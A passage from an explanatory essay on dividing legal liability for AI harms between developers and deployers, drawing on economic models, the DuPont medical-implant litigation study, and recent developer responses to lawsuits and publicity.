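| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Deployer must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and deployer 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

Both companies prefer the pair of rules to having none, but they could not achieve the same result through an informal promise. Once the developer had supplied 1.2, the deployer would do slightly better by adding only 1, for a payoff of 1.7. That would leave the developer with 1.48, less than it earned at the start. The rules make each company's promise believable, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may explain why firms sometimes ask for regulation.

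They prove that, with costs of this form and any fixed split that gives both companies some revenue, some weak rule for the deployer lowers safety. Some pair of rules also makes both companies better off and the product safer. A strict rule for the deployer alone can raise safety too. In the example, a floor of 2.5 would bring the final safety level to 2.5, but the developer would supply only about 0.26 and the deployer would earn nothing.

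#### How far the model applies to liability

The example fixes each company's share of revenue at half, but in the paper the two companies bargain over the share once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that safety can still fall if the companies choose the share that maximises their combined payoff, and they find the same in simulations of three other common bargaining models. But if the developer in the example received less than a fifth of the revenue, it would ignore the 1.8 rule and the final level would stay at 2. A deployer with enough bargaining power can therefore prevent the fall in safety in some cases.

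Liability works differently from a safety floor. Suppose the deployer faces no floor but pays damages, and each unit of safety reduces those damages by 0.2. As long as the deployer stays in business, it now adds 1.2 units of safety, the developer still supplies 1, and the final level rises to 2.2. Liability doesn't backfire here because the deployer keeps gaining from extra safety and doesn't stop at a threshold.

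Some liability rules have thresholds, however. Under negligence, a deployer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so a developer might rely on a pharmacy chain to take whatever care a court would expect of it. Even where deployer liability raises safety, it may cost more than achieving the same gain through developer liability. If the developer's cost in the example were half as high, putting the same 0.2 on the developer would raise the final level by twice as much as putting it on the deployer.

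### Why more liability for developers can also do harm

Shifting responsibility to deployers may weaken the developer's incentive to build safer models, but the evidence for making the developer liable for more is mixed.

#### Testing and disclosure

If a developer tests its model on drug interactions and finds a problem, the results may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury. They also show that the developer knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives developers a reason not to look for risks, or not to disclose those they find. Companies that make cars or chemicals have a similar incentive, but regulators can order them to test products and report hazards. In Ramakrishnan's view, AI developers face no comparable pressure, and society relies unusually heavily on them to learn what their models can do.

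The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. If someone carries out a cyberattack using a model on the developer's servers, the logs may contain evidence of it, but if the developer has published the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Fear of lawsuits could lead developers to publish weights even though this is riskier, although a court might count that choice against the developer in a negligence case.

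Probably the best argument for giving developers some protection when they warn deployers is that it gives them a reason to disclose a model's weaknesses in the system card. But the protection would not give them a reason to fix those weaknesses, and they might still avoid tests whose results would put customers off. Ramakrishnan wants developers to remain liable in negligence and regulators to make sure developers investigate risks, and does not propose shifting responsibility to deployers.

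#### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

Developers can be judgment-proof too. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Basic safeguards cost $10 million and leave a 1 per cent chance of the catastrophe, while better ones cost $50 million and leave a 0.5 per cent chance.

If the developer is liable whether or not it was careful, the better safeguards reduce its expected loss by only $25 million, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. They cost an extra $40 million, so it has no financial reason to adopt them, even though they would reduce the total expected harm by $1 billion. Under negligence, adopting them could also persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care and owes nothing, which makes them a much better investment. Either kind of liability is still a weak tool for disasters on this scale, and shifting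 it to smaller deployers would make it even weaker.

#### What happened to medical implants

A supplier that faces too much liability may stop selling to risky customers. The best evidence comes from *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019 draft; published in a journal in 2022), a study of the chemical company DuPont and other firms that sold materials to makers of medical implants.

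For decades DuPont sold its polymers to device makers with a disclaimer that the materials were not made for medical use and that the makers had to rely on their own medical judgement. It also often referred them to research on bad reactions to finished implants. This is quite similar to an AI developer publishing a usage policy with a system card.

In the 1980s, Vitek used a DuPont polymer in an artificial jaw joint. The joints began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont on behalf of 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. It had earned only a few thousand dollars from the joints, each of which contained about five cents' worth of its material.

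DuPont and several other large firms stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the suppliers that kept selling demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance or other assets to honour them.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had their own safety scandals, to separate the effect of losing suppliers from the effect of particular products failing. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had easier access to other suppliers, so a general loss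 of interest in implants is a less likely explanation. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall noticeably.

In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later, though Galasso and Luo treat that part of their analysis as illustrative, not as an estimate of the law's effect.

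The study shows that a disclaimer may not protect a wealthy supplier from lawsuits, and that the supplier may respond by leaving the market. An AI developer could similarly withdraw by banning medical uses, which would deprive patients of useful products. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this might happen, because large suppliers sell general-purpose inputs to small firms that may go bankrupt.

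But an AI developer differs from DuPont in two important ways. Implants brought DuPont almost no revenue, so it lost little by leaving the market, whereas selling access to models is central to an AI developer's business. DuPont was also in a poor position to prevent the injuries because Vitek had designed the joint, while an AI developer can retrain a model that gives wrong answers. The implant study therefore gives good reason not to make a supplier pay for faults in somebody else's design, but much less reason when the design is the supplier's own.

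The study also does not measure safety. Some of the devices that were never invented might have hurt people. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not subtract any benefit from fewer failures.

Liability doesn't always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo describe two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which higher liability generally went with more research or patenting, perhaps because it creates demand for safer products. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of leading medical device firms, they found that firms introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms' patenting did not slow.

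### What AI developers have done under pressure

AI developers have added safeguards after lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI introduced parental controls after Adam Raine's parents sued it. xAI restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people after an international scandal, as regulators were opening investigations. Ramakrishnan also notes that several developers now monitor conversations for signs of serious mental distress. The lack of such monitoring is one of the failures the lawsuits allege.

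These changes fit the view that developers respond when they bear the cost of harm. All of them concerned the developer's own chatbot or one offered by a sister company, so there was no independent business to take the blame.

Developers have left more of the safety work to deployers when another business stands between them and the user. Google let businesses using its Gemini API choose their own safety settings, and it is unclear whether OpenAI required toy makers to use its tools for detecting harmful content. One innocent explanation is that a hospital and a toy maker need different settings and know their own users better than the developer does. That is a reason to let deployers adjust a filter, but it doesn't justify letting a product for small children run without one.

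The case of Kumma, an AI teddy bear, shows that publicity can push a developer to act even when its policy makes the deployer responsible. OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker soon after the consumer group PIRG reported on the toy. But suspending one customer is cheaper than vetting all of them, and four months later PIRG found that OpenAI still did little vetting.

Lawsuits can also damage a company's reputation, and some research that Ramakrishnan cites found that this damage deters companies more than the money they have to pay. Plaintiffs have a reason to uncover and publicise what a company did wrong. Adam Raine's family, for example, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement. If the law made such plaintiffs sue the deployer instead, the developer might avoid much of the investigation as well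 as the damages. Reputation is therefore an unreliable substitute for liability, since a rule that removes the developer's liability may also reduce the threat to its reputation.

None of these episodes proves that liability makes models safer. OpenAI may already have been working on parental controls when the family sued. xAI faced angry users, regulators and possible lawsuits at the same time, so nobody can say which of them led it to act. People also tend to remember complaints that were followed by a change more than those that weren't. A new safeguard may not reduce injuries, particularly if users can get round it or move to another chatbot.

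A better test would copy the design of the implant study. Researchers would need a legal change that affected some uses of AI and not others, and would compare the safeguards for both before and after the change. The EU's new Product Liability Directive might be such a change. But a developer that sells the same model everywhere may make the same improvements everywhere, which would hide the effect.

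### Rules that keep both companies careful

Several kinds of rule could preserve the deployer's incentive without removing the developer's. The simplest is to divide the damages between them. Suppose again that training the model costs the developer $2 million and prevents ten injuries of $1 million each. The training is worthwhile for the developer if it bears more than 20 per cent of the damages. Suppose also that a pharmacy chain can connect its prescription records for $100,000 and prevent one further injury. That is worthwhile for the chain if it bears more than 10 per cent. Any split in which the developer bears between 20 and 90 per cent gives both a reason to act.

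This works because both precautions are cheap compared with the harm. If each cost 60 per cent of the damage it prevented, both would still be worth taking, but no division of the damages would persuade both companies to take them. De Chiara and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their model: giving the expert a larger share of the damages improves checking but reduces the developer's investment. A negligence rule can avoid this trade-off if courts judge well, because each company can escape liability only by taking its own precautions. An indemnity can undo either arrangement, so a legislature wanting to preserve the developer's share would have to stop the developer from passing it on by contract.

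Another possible rule makes the developer liable for a mistake if the expert deploying the model checked its answer, and the expert liable otherwise. De Chiara and colleagues find that this encourages checking, sometimes too much of it, since experts may check only to avoid being sued. The rule also stops working when models become so reliable that experts no longer bother to check. The expert is then liable for any mistake, and the developer has no reason to improve the model further.

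Hay and Spier's rule, under which the manufacturer pays only what the user can't, suits small deployers best. The developer would owe little when a solvent hospital makes a mistake but a lot when an uninsured start-up does, so it would have reason to ask for proof of insurance before unlocking medical advice. The AI LEAD Act would do the reverse, making the deployer liable when the developer can't pay.

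A legislature could also make developers' immunity depend on safeguards that work, rather than on documents as the RISE Act would. To qualify, a developer might have to get its model's rate of missed drug interactions below a set limit, have an independent laboratory repeat the test on the finished product, and test again after every major update. The developer would then have to look for the problem to earn immunity, which would reverse the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan.

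Under such a law, a developer would have little legal reason to exceed a fixed threshold, and might train its model to pass the test without improving its other answers. The threshold would have to rise as the technology improved. The law would also have to leave the deployer responsible for rules that a model can't enforce, such as making sure that a pharmacist actually reads the answers.

Ramakrishnan suggests penalties that adjust more easily. A developer that caused a catastrophe could owe extra damages if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was already using and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. A developer could also owe extra damages for any injury it wrongfully caused if it had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but Ramakrishnan doubts they could fully offset the incentive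 liability gives developers not to investigate.
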